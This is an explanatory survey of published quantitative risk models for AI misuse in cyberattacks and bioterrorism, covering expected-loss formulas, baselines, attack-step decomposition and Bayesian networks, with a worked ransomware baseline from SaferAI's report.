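# Published quantitative risk models for frontier AI, 2024 to 2026

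## What a quantitative risk model of AI misuse is

A quantitative risk model of AI misuse is an explicit calculation that links an ability of an AI system, such as finding flaws in software, to the probability and size of a harm that people could use the system to cause. Nuclear engineers and aviation regulators have relied on such calculations for decades. The practice is new for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and most published models date from 2025 and 2026. Two nonprofits, SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), produced many of them. The models cover deliberate misuse of AI for cyberattacks, biological attacks and, to a lesser extent, fraud.

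### From a test score to a harm

AI developers learn what a new model can do largely by testing it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Many then compare the results with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they have committed to extra safeguards. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object that this approach measures the source of a risk rather than the risk itself.

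Suppose a new model solves 60 of 100 hacking exercises and its predecessor solved 40. Nobody can work out from those scores how many criminals would use the new model, how often they would attack, how well their victims defend themselves or what a break-in costs. The scores also don't show whether attacks would succeed much more often, which depends partly on how often criminals already succeed without the AI. If they manage one step of an attack 95 times in 100, an AI that never fails at that step makes them about 5% more successful, assuming the rest of the attack stays as hard as before. If they manage it only 5 times in 100, the same AI makes them 20 times as successful.

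In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) asks how much more likely a major epidemic would be if an AI system enabled 10% more science graduates to synthesise an influenza virus. A study could measure that 10% increase, but the answer also depends on how many people have the training, how many of them would want to attack, how many the authorities would stop, whether the virus would spread and how many people it would kill. After a 2024 study of AI help with biological threats, OpenAI likewise reported that it was hard to translate the results into a calibrated threshold for risk.

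In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report on self-spreading malware, Halstead and Righetti (2026) point out that it is difficult to tell whether a low test score means a model is safe, just as it is difficult to tell whether a high score means it is too risky. Murray and colleagues add that an ability that looks tolerable alone may become a concern when combined with another.

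Risk modellers try to supply the missing step by writing out everything that has to happen between the ability and the harm. They begin with a scenario, one defined combination of attacker, target and method. Several describe attackers using a scale of "operational capacity" from RAND, a US research organisation. It runs from OC1, roughly a hobbyist with a few days and $1,000, to OC5, the most capable states. Modellers often describe cyberattack methods using the MITRE catalogue, a public reference that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, or objectives, such as getting into a network or moving around inside it. SaferAI's cyber report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett and colleagues, December 2025), covers nine scenarios. Its first version lists Murray as first author.

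Next the modellers split the scenario into risk factors, the separate quantities in the calculation, and estimate each one as it would stand without AI. To estimate AI's effect, they pick a risk indicator, something measurable such as a benchmark score, and ask specialists what each risk factor would become if attackers had an AI that reached a given score. Structured procedures of this sort are called expert elicitation. The experts give numerical estimates with uncertainty ranges, and often discuss their differences and then revise. This makes the link from score to harm explicit, but the link rests far more on judgement than on measurement, which is one reason to write the assumptions down. For AI and cyberattacks, the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, similarly recommends stating which tools, skills and resources an attack requires and how capable the attackers are.

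### The basic formula

Most of the calculations are variations on one product:

expected annual loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × harm per success

Expected annual loss is the average harm per year over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Barrett and colleagues use these four factors and express the result in dollars. Righetti applies the same idea with six parameters and expresses the result in deaths.

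| Risk factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Probability of success | 5% | 7.5% | 1.5 |
| Harm per success | $1 million | $1.1 million | 1.1 |
| Expected annual loss | $10 million | $24.75 million | 2.475 |

Without AI, the 100 attackers make 200 attempts a year. Ten succeed on average, and the expected loss is $10 million. This loss is the baseline, the estimated risk if attackers had no useful help from AI. With AI, there are 300 attempts and an average of 22.5 successes, each slightly more costly, so the expected loss is $24.75 million. The marginal risk is the risk with AI minus the baseline, here $14.75 million a year. Uplift is the change that attackers' use of AI causes, either in one risk factor or in the total. The total uplift here is a factor of 2.475.

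The total more than doubled even though no single factor rose by more than half, because the ratios multiply. If AI had changed only one factor at a time, the increases would have been $2 million, $2.5 million, $5 million and $1 million, which add up to $10.5 million. The other $4.25 million comes from the factors changing together. Calculating how much of the marginal risk is due to a higher success rate therefore requires a rule for dividing that remainder among the factors.

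How much risk an uplift factor adds depends on the baseline. An uplift of 2.475 times adds $14.75 million to a baseline of $10 million, and $14.75 billion to one of $10 billion. Papers also define the baseline differently. Barrett and colleagues assume that attackers make little or no use of AI, whereas Halstead and Righetti assume no further improvement in AI, so their baseline includes any help attackers already get from it. If AI already helps attackers, the second definition gives a smaller uplift for the same eventual risk. In biology, it can be hard to establish a baseline at all. Experts whose views the Federation of American Scientists (2026) collected pointed to uncertain biological data and the hands-on knowledge that laboratory work requires, both of which complicate measuring AI's contribution.

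An average can also hide the difference between frequent small losses and rare catastrophic ones. Ten thefts of $1 million every year and a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of a $10 billion catastrophe have the same expected annual loss, $10 million, but few governments would treat them alike. Murray and colleagues therefore want models to describe the whole distribution of damage, including the probability that annual damage exceeds a given sum.

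The inputs are uncertain too. If experts can only say that the success rate in the example is between 2% and 15%, the baseline ranges from $4 million to $30 million, even with the other three factors held fixed. Modellers usually handle this with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each factor from the range the experts gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the inputs make the total, but not whether the formula is right.

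Multiplying the averages gives the correct average total only if the factors vary independently, but more criminals tend to attack when attacks are more profitable. If the baseline instead has two equally likely cases, one with 80 attackers and a 2.5% success rate per attempt and the other with 120 attackers and a 7.5% success rate, the averages are still 100 attackers and 5%, but the expected loss is $11 million instead of $10 million. Defenders can lower the expected loss below the product of the averages by spending more on security as their losses grow.

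### Four kinds of published number

The figures cited as estimates of AI risk come from quite different procedures, which readers often confuse. Only some of the figures come from a risk model.

The $24.75 million above is a modelled expected loss. Readers who disagree with it can adjust one factor and see how the total changes, and Righetti put a calculator online for this purpose. But the total omits anything the modeller left out of the formula.

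For a directly elicited forecast, researchers skip the formula and ask experts or practised forecasters for the final estimate, usually under a stated condition, such as how likely an attack of a given size would be if AI had a given capability. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) collected forecasts of this type in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. Respondents can account for whatever they think is relevant, including how defenders would react, but it is harder to find out why two respondents disagree. Halstead and Righetti used both a formula and direct forecasts because the structure of their model might be wrong. Agreement between the two is somewhat reassuring, but less so than agreement between separate groups would be, because the respondents who gave the direct estimates had read an earlier version of the same report.

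Index scores rank AI models but don't estimate harm. Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber services, introduced one such score, the "Cyber Weapon Index", in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). A move from 40 to 80 on a risk index does not mean twice the damage, because nobody has worked out how many attackers would use the higher-scoring model or what their victims would lose. Nor do gains described in reports on capability trends, such as the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of tests of frontier systems, imply a proportional increase in harm.

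Market projections extend an estimate of current losses, such as those from fraud, at an assumed growth rate. For example, $10 billion growing at 30% a year becomes about $22 billion after three years. This total may include crimes committed without AI, and part of the growth may come from more commerce moving online or victims reporting more crimes. The projection is comparable to a marginal risk only if the analyst also estimates what losses would have been without AI and subtracts them.

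A few of the main publications fit none of these descriptions exactly. A SaferAI pilot of March 2025 was mostly an attempt to map scores on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, to estimates of risk. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates what cybercrime costs, to give others a baseline. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* mainly analyzes what holds attackers back.

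| Publisher and work | Date | Harm | Type of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, study of AI help with biological threats | 2024 | Biological attack | Test of uplift in human participants; no estimate of harm |
| SaferAI, pilot | March 2025 | Cyberattack | Mapping from benchmark scores to risk |
| Forecasting Research Institute, Williams and colleagues | July 2025 | Biological attack | Directly elicited forecast |
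| SaferAI, Murray and colleagues | December 2025 | Several, with cyberattack as the test case | Method for building risk models |
| SaferAI, Barrett and colleagues | December 2025 | Economic damage from cyberattacks | Modelled expected loss |
| GovAI, Righetti | December 2025 | Deaths in an epidemic that a lone attacker causes | Modelled expected loss, with reviewers' forecasts |
| GovAI, Lukosiute and colleagues | March 2026 | Economic damage from cybercrime | Baseline, and the uplift needed to add fixed sums to it |
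| GovAI, Halstead and Righetti | July 2026 | Economic damage from computer worms | Modelled expected loss and directly elicited forecast |
| GovAI, power-grid report | July 2026 | Blackout costing $100 billion | Analysis of what limits attackers |
| Booz Allen | 2026 | None estimated | Index score |

### Who wants such numbers

Barrett and colleagues describe four groups that could use these models. Security teams could see where AI helps attackers most and put their defences there. People who design tests could look for the risk factors that experts are least sure about. Developers could weigh a release against the harm they expect from it, and check whether a safeguard reduces that harm enough. Regulators could set limits in terms of harm, as they do in other industries. For example, the US aviation regulator requires that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than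 once per billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to one catastrophic event in about 114,000 aircraft years.

AI has no agreed limit of this kind. Halstead and Righetti note that California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI developers, uses a threshold of $1 billion in economic harm, while OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion. A developer cannot tell from a benchmark score whether a model exceeds either threshold. A risk model with good enough estimates might show this, but choosing between $1 billion and $100 billion would still be a political decision.

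Risk modelling has a regulatory use in the European Union, where providers of general-purpose AI can use a voluntary Code of Practice to comply with the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, providers of the most advanced models commit to use "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" and to estimate the probability and severity of harm. They must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over AI; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The risk models in the table cover cyber offence and part of the first risk.

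Under the Code, a risk estimate can be a probability range multiplied by a range of damage in euros, or a verbal rating such as "moderate". To decide whether these four risks are acceptable, signatories define tiers by what a model can do, and may add risk estimates. A company could therefore follow the Code without publishing an expected loss.

Jan and Charbel (2025) argue in *A Call for Better Risk Modelling* that if outside researchers advance the field, the words "state-of-the-art" should in theory require signatories to adopt the improved methods. Their literature search, done partly with an AI model, found fewer than ten papers that model catastrophic risk from frontier AI. They also list reasons for doubt. Unprecedented catastrophes leave no failure data, a detailed account of an attack might help an attacker, and experts and forecasters can disagree by a factor of a hundred.

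Barrett and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They argue for publishing them because experts can trace a disagreement to a specific number, which is hard to do with a word like "significant". Murray and colleagues make a related point about error. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses do not change, the modelers have a specific mismatch to explain.

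## How cyberattack models break an attack into steps

Ransomware attackers have to get into a company's network, find the machines that matter, take control of them and lock the files before anyone stops them. The "probability of success" in the basic formula therefore combines the probabilities of several steps, and the result depends a good deal on how the modeller divides the attack into steps. Barrett and colleagues broke down nine attacks in this way.

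### Choosing the nine scenarios

They began with five features that distinguish attacks: the attacker, the target, the method, the intent and the target's level of defence. They then dropped intent, because the attacker and method together suggest it, and level of defence, because the choice of target largely determines it.

For the remaining three, Barrett and colleagues started from existing lists so that others could repeat the exercise. They took the attackers from RAND's scale, which rates operations rather than people, so an "OC3 attacker" here means one who can manage operations up to OC3. For targets, they sorted the sectors that US and British agencies class as critical infrastructure into four groups: organisations with money or valuable data, organisations that interest spies, utilities and plants that depend on industrial control systems, and transport and emergency services.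 For methods, they started from a list that Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind had compiled from real attempts to use AI in attacks. Many of its entries, such as phishing (sending deceptive messages), describe only one step of an attack, so Barrett and colleagues worked with security specialists to write fuller descriptions that run from the first contact to the damage.

Combining attackers, targets and methods gives far more scenarios than anyone could model, so the researchers used four principles to reduce the number. They favoured attacks that have happened often. They removed unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. They kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make more than a negligible difference, and they removed near-duplicates.

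| Scenario | Attacker | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Phishing | OC1: an amateur with up to $1,000 | Small and medium-sized firms, regional banks | Deceptive emails, then false payment details on a genuine invoice |
| 2. Data breach | OC2: one to three people with about $10,000 | Clinics, law firms, schools and other holders of private data | Log in with purchased passwords, steal data and threaten to publish it |
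| 3. Initial access broker | OC2 | Firms with 50 to 250 employees | Phishing emails that install password-stealing software; sell the passwords to other criminals |
| 4. Denial of service | OC3: about ten professionals with up to $1 million | Banks, retailers, telecom and internet companies | Flood the target with traffic for hours or days, sometimes for a ransom |
| 5. Ransomware, smaller firm | OC3 | Firms with 75 to 250 employees | Break in through a public web application, steal the data and encrypt it |
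| 6. Ransomware, large firm | OC3 | Firms with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion | As in scenario 5 |
| 7. Infrastructure, smaller | OC4: a leading cyber-capable institution | Regional electricity distributor with about 500,000 customers | Move from the office network into the control systems and cut the power |
| 8. Infrastructure, larger | OC4 | Multi-state utility with 7 to 9 million customers | As in scenario 7 |
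| 9. Espionage | OC5: one of the most capable states | Defence, government and communications | Malware that keeps changing its form to avoid detection; steal data |

The two ransomware scenarios form a pair, as do the two infrastructure scenarios. Barrett and colleagues paired them this way to see whether AI would let the same kind of attacker take on bigger and better-defended victims.

Favoring common attacks gives modelers more data for estimating a baseline, but it leaves out attacks that AI might make possible for the first time. Barrett and colleagues give the example of amateurs attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If nobody attempts this today, the baseline numbers of attackers and attempts are zero, and multiplying them by an uplift factor still gives zero. Modelers would have to choose an absolute number of future attackers with almost no evidence.

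The third principle has the opposite effect. The modellers chose nine scenarios where they expected AI to help, so the average uplift across them is probably higher than the average across all cybercrime. The nine scenarios also don't add up to the world's total cyber risk. None covers transport or emergency services, for instance, and Barrett and colleagues often narrowed a scenario to make the estimates more accurate. The totals are in dollars, so they would not include deaths from a long blackout.

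### From tactics to steps

The candidate steps come from the MITRE catalogue's 14 tactics: reconnaissance, resource development (preparing tools and infrastructure), initial access, execution of malicious code, persistence, privilege escalation, defence evasion, credential access, discovery, lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others), collection, command and control, exfiltration and impact. Barrett and colleagues preferred this catalogue to Lockheed Martin's shorter Cyber Kill Chain because the larger set can describe both a simple scam and a state's espionage operation.

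For each scenario, they went through all 14 tactics and kept one only if failing at it would clearly ruin the attack. The amateur in the phishing scenario, for example, does not need to spread through a network, so that model has no lateral movement step. They included the impact tactic only where it covers something the other steps don't, such as encrypting files in a ransomware attack.

Cyberattack models sometimes set the success rate of a preparatory tactic, such as reconnaissance or getting tools ready, to 100%. An attacker who never finishes preparing doesn't launch an attack, so that failure appears in the formula as fewer attempts. An attacker who prepares badly still attacks but is less likely to succeed at later steps. The models sometimes treat defence evasion the same way, because an intruder's skill at hiding already affects the chance of success at other steps. This avoids counting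 the same failure twice, but AI's help with reconnaissance then has no number of its own. An expert has to remember to include it when estimating something else, such as the chance that an employee clicks on a link, and could easily forget.

Some tactics cover several quite different activities, which MITRE calls techniques. Barrett and colleagues split a tactic into techniques only when:

- AI's ability at each technique calls for a different measurement;
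- the techniques are essential to the scenario;
- enough is known about how the attackers actually proceed (for states, initial access stays whole, because their methods vary widely and often remain secret);
- the tactic doesn't already succeed nearly every time, since splitting it would then hardly change the result.

The models combine the techniques in one of three ways. Suppose one technique works 30% of the time and another 40%, independently.

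| Rule | Meaning | Chance that the tactic succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| AND | The attacker needs both | 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% |
| OR | Either is enough, and the attacker can try both | 0.3 + 0.4 − (0.3 × 0.4) = 58% |
| CHOICE | Either is enough, but the attacker can try only one | Between 30% and 40%, depending on the choice |

The formula for OR is P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B). Subtracting the product corrects for double-counting the cases where both techniques work. The formula holds only if the techniques succeed or fail independently. If both depend on the same weakness, such as a firm's lack of staff training, they will tend to work on the same victims, and the true figure could be as low as 40%. The choice between AND and OR matters even more, since the same two techniques give 12% under AND and 58% under OR.

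### Why not draw the actual network?

Security engineers use attack trees, which the cryptographer Bruce Schneier described in 1999, to map the routes an intruder could take to a goal and the steps along each route. They resemble the trees that nuclear engineers use to trace how a fault could lead to an accident. Barrett and colleagues considered drawing an attack tree for a typical company network and using that network to represent all targets of the same type.

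They rejected this for three reasons. AI may help in different ways on different networks, which a single "typical" network would hide. There is little data on how often attackers succeed against specific network layouts. A detailed tree also has so many branches with interdependent probabilities that experts might never finish estimating them.

These are good reasons for simplifying the diagram, but experts must now account for some of the removed complexity in their estimates. An intruder may spread from machine to machine (lateral movement) five times in one attack, and the fifth time is usually easier than the first because the same trick works again. A tree could show five separate moves. Barrett and colleagues instead ask for a single probability that all of the lateral movement in the attack succeeds, and they acknowledge that this question is hard and may get poorer answers. Their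 models also contain only one route through each attack, so an intruder whose first method fails can't try another unless an OR rule covers it.

Modellers could also measure the resources a step requires instead of its probability of success. Rodriguez and colleagues looked for bottlenecks, meaning steps that take up at least 10% of the resources an attack requires, and then measured how much AI reduces the resources those steps need. Murray and colleagues compare this approach with their own. They chose likelihood partly because it might apply more widely across types of risk. If AI reduces the resources a step needs without making it more likely to succeed, their method captures the change only if the experts raise their estimates of the number of attackers or attempts.

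### Multiplying the steps

An attack in these models succeeds only if every step does. Writing s₁, s₂ and so on for success at each step, and using a vertical bar to mean "given", the exact rule from probability theory is:

P(attack succeeds) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁ and s₂) × … 

Each term in the product is the chance that a step succeeds, given that all earlier steps have succeeded. Barrett and colleagues shorten this condition, asking experts for the chance that each step succeeds given success at the previous step and a particular benchmark score for the attacker's AI.

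Multiplying many probabilities magnifies small changes in each one. If an attack has ten steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 10.7% of the time. At 90% per step, it succeeds 34.9% of the time, or 3.25 times as often. The same improvement would make a five-step attack 1.8 times as likely to succeed and a 14-step attack 5.2 times as likely. So a modeller who splits an attack into more steps will find more uplift, unless the experts realise that each step is now smaller and adjust their estimates.

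Errors grow in the same way. If the true figure at each step is 80% and the experts estimate 90%, their overall estimate will be more than three times too high. Dividing the risk with AI by the baseline risk cancels some of this error if the experts overestimate both by the same proportion, but none of it if they judge the baseline well and overestimate only the risk with AI.

One shortcut can make the model underestimate how much AI helps attackers. To save the experts' time, Barrett and colleagues did not ask them for new estimates of any factor whose baseline probability was already 85% or higher. Leaving out one such step makes little difference, because raising it to 100% would increase the attack's chance of success by at most 18%. But if an attack has five steps at 85%, raising all of them to 100% would more than double its chance of success, and the model would include none of that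 increase.

### The Bayesian network

A Bayesian network connects all these parts. It is a graph in which each node represents an uncertain quantity and each arrow means that the probabilities at one node depend on the value of another. The top node is the benchmark score, which Barrett and colleagues express as the hardest benchmark task the AI can complete in a single attempt. Below it are the four factors of the basic formula, which depend on the score and include a separate success rate for each tactic or technique. The final node is the expected annual loss. A user can enter one score, or a range of scores if the AI's ability is uncertain.

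Bayesian networks can usually run in both directions, so a doctor could use one to predict the likely symptoms of a disease or to infer the likely disease from observed symptoms. Barrett and colleagues collected only enough numbers to run theirs forwards, from a benchmark score to a loss. They note that it cannot be used, for example, to calculate the chance of success at one tactic given success at another. This hardly matters for their purpose, because they need only the product.

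### What the simplifications change

Treating every step as necessary tends to make attacks look harder than they are, because intruders take some steps that help but that the attack could succeed without. If two of the ten steps at 80% were optional, the chance of success would be 16.8% instead of 10.7%. The rule that a tactic counts only if its failure could ruin the attack should exclude most optional steps, but modellers have to judge each case.

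The effect of treating each step as either a full success or a full failure is harder to assess, because it could push the estimate either way. If a thief copies half of a database before someone cuts the connection, the model counts the exfiltration as failed and the damage as zero, even though the company was harmed. An intruder who gets in but leaves traces counts as fully successful at initial access, even though the traces make him easier to catch at a later step. Barrett and colleagues discuss this second case and say that future versions should include it.

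The access broker fits the structure worst. A broker prepares one phishing campaign and sends it to hundreds or thousands of people, so some steps happen once per campaign and others once per victim. Barrett and colleagues handle this by setting the campaign-level steps to 100%. The larger problem is that most of the harm occurs after the broker has finished, when another criminal buys and uses the passwords. Barrett and colleagues estimate this last stage only roughly, and only for ransomware, although buyers could use the passwords in other ways. They suggest that a future version could feed the broker's results into a separate ransomware model.

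Independence is the simplification that can do the most damage, and the models are more careful about it than a plain product would be. Suppose that half of all targets are poorly defended, and an intruder succeeds at each step 90% of the time against them. The other half are well defended, and the intruder succeeds at each step only 10% of the time. Averaged over all targets, every step succeeds 50% of the time. The estimate for a ten-step attack then depends on which question the modeller puts to the experts, even if they answer it perfectly:

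| Question about each step | Resulting chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|
| How often does this step succeed? | 0.1% |
| How often does it succeed when the previous step did? | 8.4% |
| How often does it succeed when all the earlier steps did? | 17.4% |

The last figure is correct. An intruder who has already completed several steps is almost certainly inside a poorly defended company and will probably complete the rest. The first question leaves this out.

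Barrett and colleagues ask the second question, and argue that it is equivalent to the third because failure at any step ends the attack. The two are equivalent if an intruder must complete every earlier step to reach the next one, since success at step six then implies success at steps one to five. Experts who picture an attack in sequence will probably assume this when they answer. But Barrett and colleagues also say that the probabilities need not be multiplied in the order the steps occur. When the two orders differ, success at the "previous" step no longer guarantees success at the others, and the estimate could fall towards the middle row of the table. The problem should be milder in practice than in this example, because each scenario specifies a fairly narrow type of victim.

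Making every factor depend on the same benchmark score also helps, since a more capable AI then improves several steps at once. The shared score can't account for causes unrelated to AI, such as a police operation that reduces both the number of attackers and their success rate. It also can't account for more criminals joining in when attacks pay better. Experts can allow for this in their estimates of the number of attackers, but in the simulation, randomly drawing an unusually high success rate doesn't increase the number of attackers.

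A single expert's estimates also depend on one another. Someone who thinks AI will greatly increase the number of attackers may well think it will greatly increase their success rate too. The simulation therefore takes all the factors in any one draw from the same expert. If one expert expects AI to double each of the four main factors and another expects no change, keeping their answers separate gives totals of 16 times and 1 times the baseline, for an average of 8.5. Averaging the experts factor by factor first would give 1.5 for each factor, and a total of only about 5.1 times the baseline.

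### Berkeley's network for setting thresholds

A month after the SaferAI report, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley proposed a different use for the same tool. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) criticize AI developers' published capability thresholds for relying on words such as "meaningful" and "significant" and for treating risk as either present or absent. They propose calculating the probability that an AI system has crossed a threshold.

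Their sample threshold is crossed if an AI's knowledge, tool use and ease of access change attackers' methods so much that defenders can't keep up, or cause a "rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape". They concede that this wording has some of the vagueness they criticise in others. To make it measurable, they divide attackers' methods into six activities, including social engineering (manipulating people), which they divide further into phishing and deepfakes.

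The nodes for phishing include AI's command of language, the credibility of the message, the type of attacker, how often defences detect phishing and how quickly defenders adapt. Each node can have several states. The increase in phishing volume due to AI, for example, has four. The final node in the illustration is whether an employee opens a malicious email.

Such a network can use many kinds of evidence, including benchmark scores, attempts to get around an AI's safeguards, prices on criminal markets, counts of past attacks and experiments on people. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which 54% of recipients clicked on links in messages from a fully automated AI system. The click rate was about the same for messages from human experts and 12% for ordinary phishing messages. Heiding and colleagues also found that an AI model detected 97.25% of phishing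 messages with no false alarms.

These figures show why it is useful to include defenders in the network. Out of 1,000 AI-written messages, a filter that good would let through about 28, and at the same click rate about 15 people would click. Without a filter, 1,000 ordinary messages would get 120 clicks. This rough calculation again assumes independence, but the messages that fool a filter may be the ones most likely to fool a person. Still, it suggests that the effect of AI on phishing could depend as much on who installs good filters as on how well the AI writes. Barrett and colleagues largely leave out such reactions by defenders because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster, though they say that others could add them.

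Some of the evidence is less direct. An industry group counted about 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 275,000 in the same quarter of 2020. Part of that rise came before chatbots were widely available, so modelers can't enter the fourfold increase in the network as an effect of AI.

When data are scarce, Jackson and colleagues would start with expert estimates and weight each one as if it came from a set number of observed cases. In the simplest version, an expert's estimate of 30% with a weight of 20 cases counts as 6 successes in 20. If researchers then observe 40 successes in 80 real cases, the combined estimate becomes 46 in 100. Barrett and colleagues have no comparable procedure for updating their estimates with new incident data, so their link between benchmark scores and risk stays fixed until someone asks the experts again.

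The output would be probabilities for states such as "low", "high" and "intolerable". A developer or regulator could use these to decide whether to monitor an AI system more closely, restrict its release or require more safeguards. Users could also run the network backwards, reasoning from effects to causes, which Barrett and colleagues' network doesn't support. For example, if employees began to open many more malicious emails, the network could indicate whether better messages or weaker filters were the more likely cause.

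A threshold network would require far more numbers than the model by Barrett and colleagues, which needs one probability per step for each level of AI ability. Jackson and colleagues criticise two-state nodes for leaving out partial success and interactions between factors, but a node with four states that depends on three other nodes with three states each requires 81 separate probabilities, three for each of the 27 combinations. A large threshold network would face much the same objection that led Barrett and colleagues to reject attack trees.

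Jackson and colleagues also present Bayesian networks as an alternative to Monte Carlo simulation, which they say typically requires historical data. The SaferAI models combine the two methods and estimate AI's effect mainly from expert judgement, so the methods seem less distinct than Jackson and colleagues suggest.

The Berkeley network is only an illustration so far. Jackson and colleagues call their trial versions "toy" models and say that no standard method yet exists for turning test results into the probabilities the nodes require. The phishing example also stops much earlier in an attack than any of SaferAI's models. Opening an email is at most part of initial access, and the example doesn't estimate how many opened emails lead to break-ins or what those break-ins cost. To use it for a decision about releasing an AI system, someone would have to add those later steps or set a limit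 on the number of opened emails.

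## Estimating risk without AI

Modellers have to construct a baseline for how many attackers there would be without AI and how often they would succeed, because no records show this directly. Older crime records describe a time with different software, defences and gangs, and some of the attackers in the newest records already use AI. Modellers have plenty of data on ransomware, though most of it is flawed, but they have almost none on deliberate epidemics and need different methods for them.

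### A ransomware baseline, factor by factor

Barrett and colleagues publish one of their nine baselines in full, in Appendix E of their report. It covers a ransomware attack on a smaller firm, with yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million. In this scenario, a gang of about ten people, known as an "affiliate", rents ransomware from a larger criminal group and pays with a share of each ransom. The gang breaks in through a known flaw that the victim has not yet patched.

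No agency counts such gangs, so the modellers started from all affiliates and narrowed the number down. LockBit, a ransomware group that police disrupted in February 2024, had about 190 affiliates at its height. They assumed 150 for each of the three largest groups and 50 for each of five others, which makes 700. From there:

- about 200 of the 700 are ten-person gangs;
- 40% of those go after firms of this size, which leaves 80;
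- 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, which leaves 32;
- 29% of those get in through a software flaw, which leaves about 10.

For the third step, Barrett and colleagues consulted sources that report data theft in 30% to 96% of ransomware cases, partly because the sources define the cases differently. The modellers chose 40% because it was the most directly usable number. Using 90% would have given them about 21 gangs and doubled the expected loss.

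For the number of attempts per gang, they made three separate calculations:

- An attempt takes about five person-days on average, since many fail quickly. Six people could manage six a week, which the modellers halved because a small gang would struggle to coordinate so many. This gives about 150 a year.
- Past cases suggest three or four successful attacks per person per year. If 10% of attempts succeed, that means about 35 attempts per person, or 350 for the gang.
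- A gang that wants one paid ransom a month needs 400 attempts, if 10% succeed and 30% of the victims pay.

They settled on 200 and gave most weight to the first calculation.

For the chance of success, they set reconnaissance and preparation to 100% and estimated nine further steps:

| Step | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% | 25–90% | Attackers pick flaws that they can exploit reliably; no direct figures |
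| Execution | 50% | 20–90% | About half of companies have advanced detection tools, but small ones may lack staff to act on alerts |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 25–90% | Only 34% of medium-sized firms use multi-factor login |
| Discovery | 85% | 70–95% | Small firms' networks are often undivided and easy to scan |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 50–80% | As for discovery, but some firms keep an isolated backup |
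| Collection | 90% | 75–95% | Only 17% of small businesses encrypt their data |
| Command and control | 90% | 80–100% | Few small firms restrict outgoing traffic |
| Exfiltration | 85% | 70–90% | Few have tools that detect data leaving |
| Impact (encryption) | 80% | 60–90% | 58% of backups fail during recovery |

The nine values multiply to 6.4%. The statistics in the last column help a modeller choose between a high number and a low one, but a modeller can't calculate 70% from the fact that a third of firms use multi-factor login. The success rate is mostly judgement, which is why several of the ranges are wide.

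The last factor is harm. In a 2025 survey by Sophos, a security company, firms of about this size put the cost of recovering from an attack at $638,000, including downtime. The modellers rounded this to $650,000. They also assumed that 30% of victims pay a ransom, averaging $550,000, which adds an average of $165,000 per successful attack.

| Factor | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
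| Gangs | 10 | 1–40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75–500 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | See the steps above |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $300,000–$1.5 million |
| Ransom, averaged over all victims | $165,000 | $50,000–$400,000 |

Rounding the harm to $0.8 million gives 10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year from 128 successful attacks. This figure multiplies the most likely values, so it isn't quite an expected loss. The average is probably higher, because the ranges for gangs, attempts and costs all extend further above their most likely values than below them.

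One cybersecurity expert reviewed each of the nine baselines in full, and Barrett and colleagues typically accepted the expert's suggested changes. Appendix E contains only the resulting values, so readers can't tell which ones the expert corrected or by how much.

The modellers checked the result against outside figures. Each gang would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs. If all of the roughly 3,000 people they believe work as affiliates earned that much, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million. This comparison is reassuring about the ransom estimate, but it doesn't cover recovery costs, which make up four-fifths of the harm in this baseline.

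### Failed attempts and changing ransoms

Most failed break-ins leave no public record. The available figures tend to count either successes alone or nearly everything. One source in Appendix E gives 493 million ransomware attempts for 2022, or more than 400 a day for each of those 3,000 criminals. That figure probably includes every scan or phishing email.

At best, modellers can determine from the data only the number of successful attacks, which is attempts multiplied by the success rate. Suppose a gang completes 20 attacks a year. It could be making 200 attempts and succeeding 10% of the time, or 40 attempts and succeeding half the time, and the baseline loss would be the same. If AI raised the success rate to 60%, the gang would complete 120 attacks a year in the first case and 24 in the second. A modeller can therefore have the right baseline total and still be wrong by a factor of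 five about the number of attacks with AI uplift.

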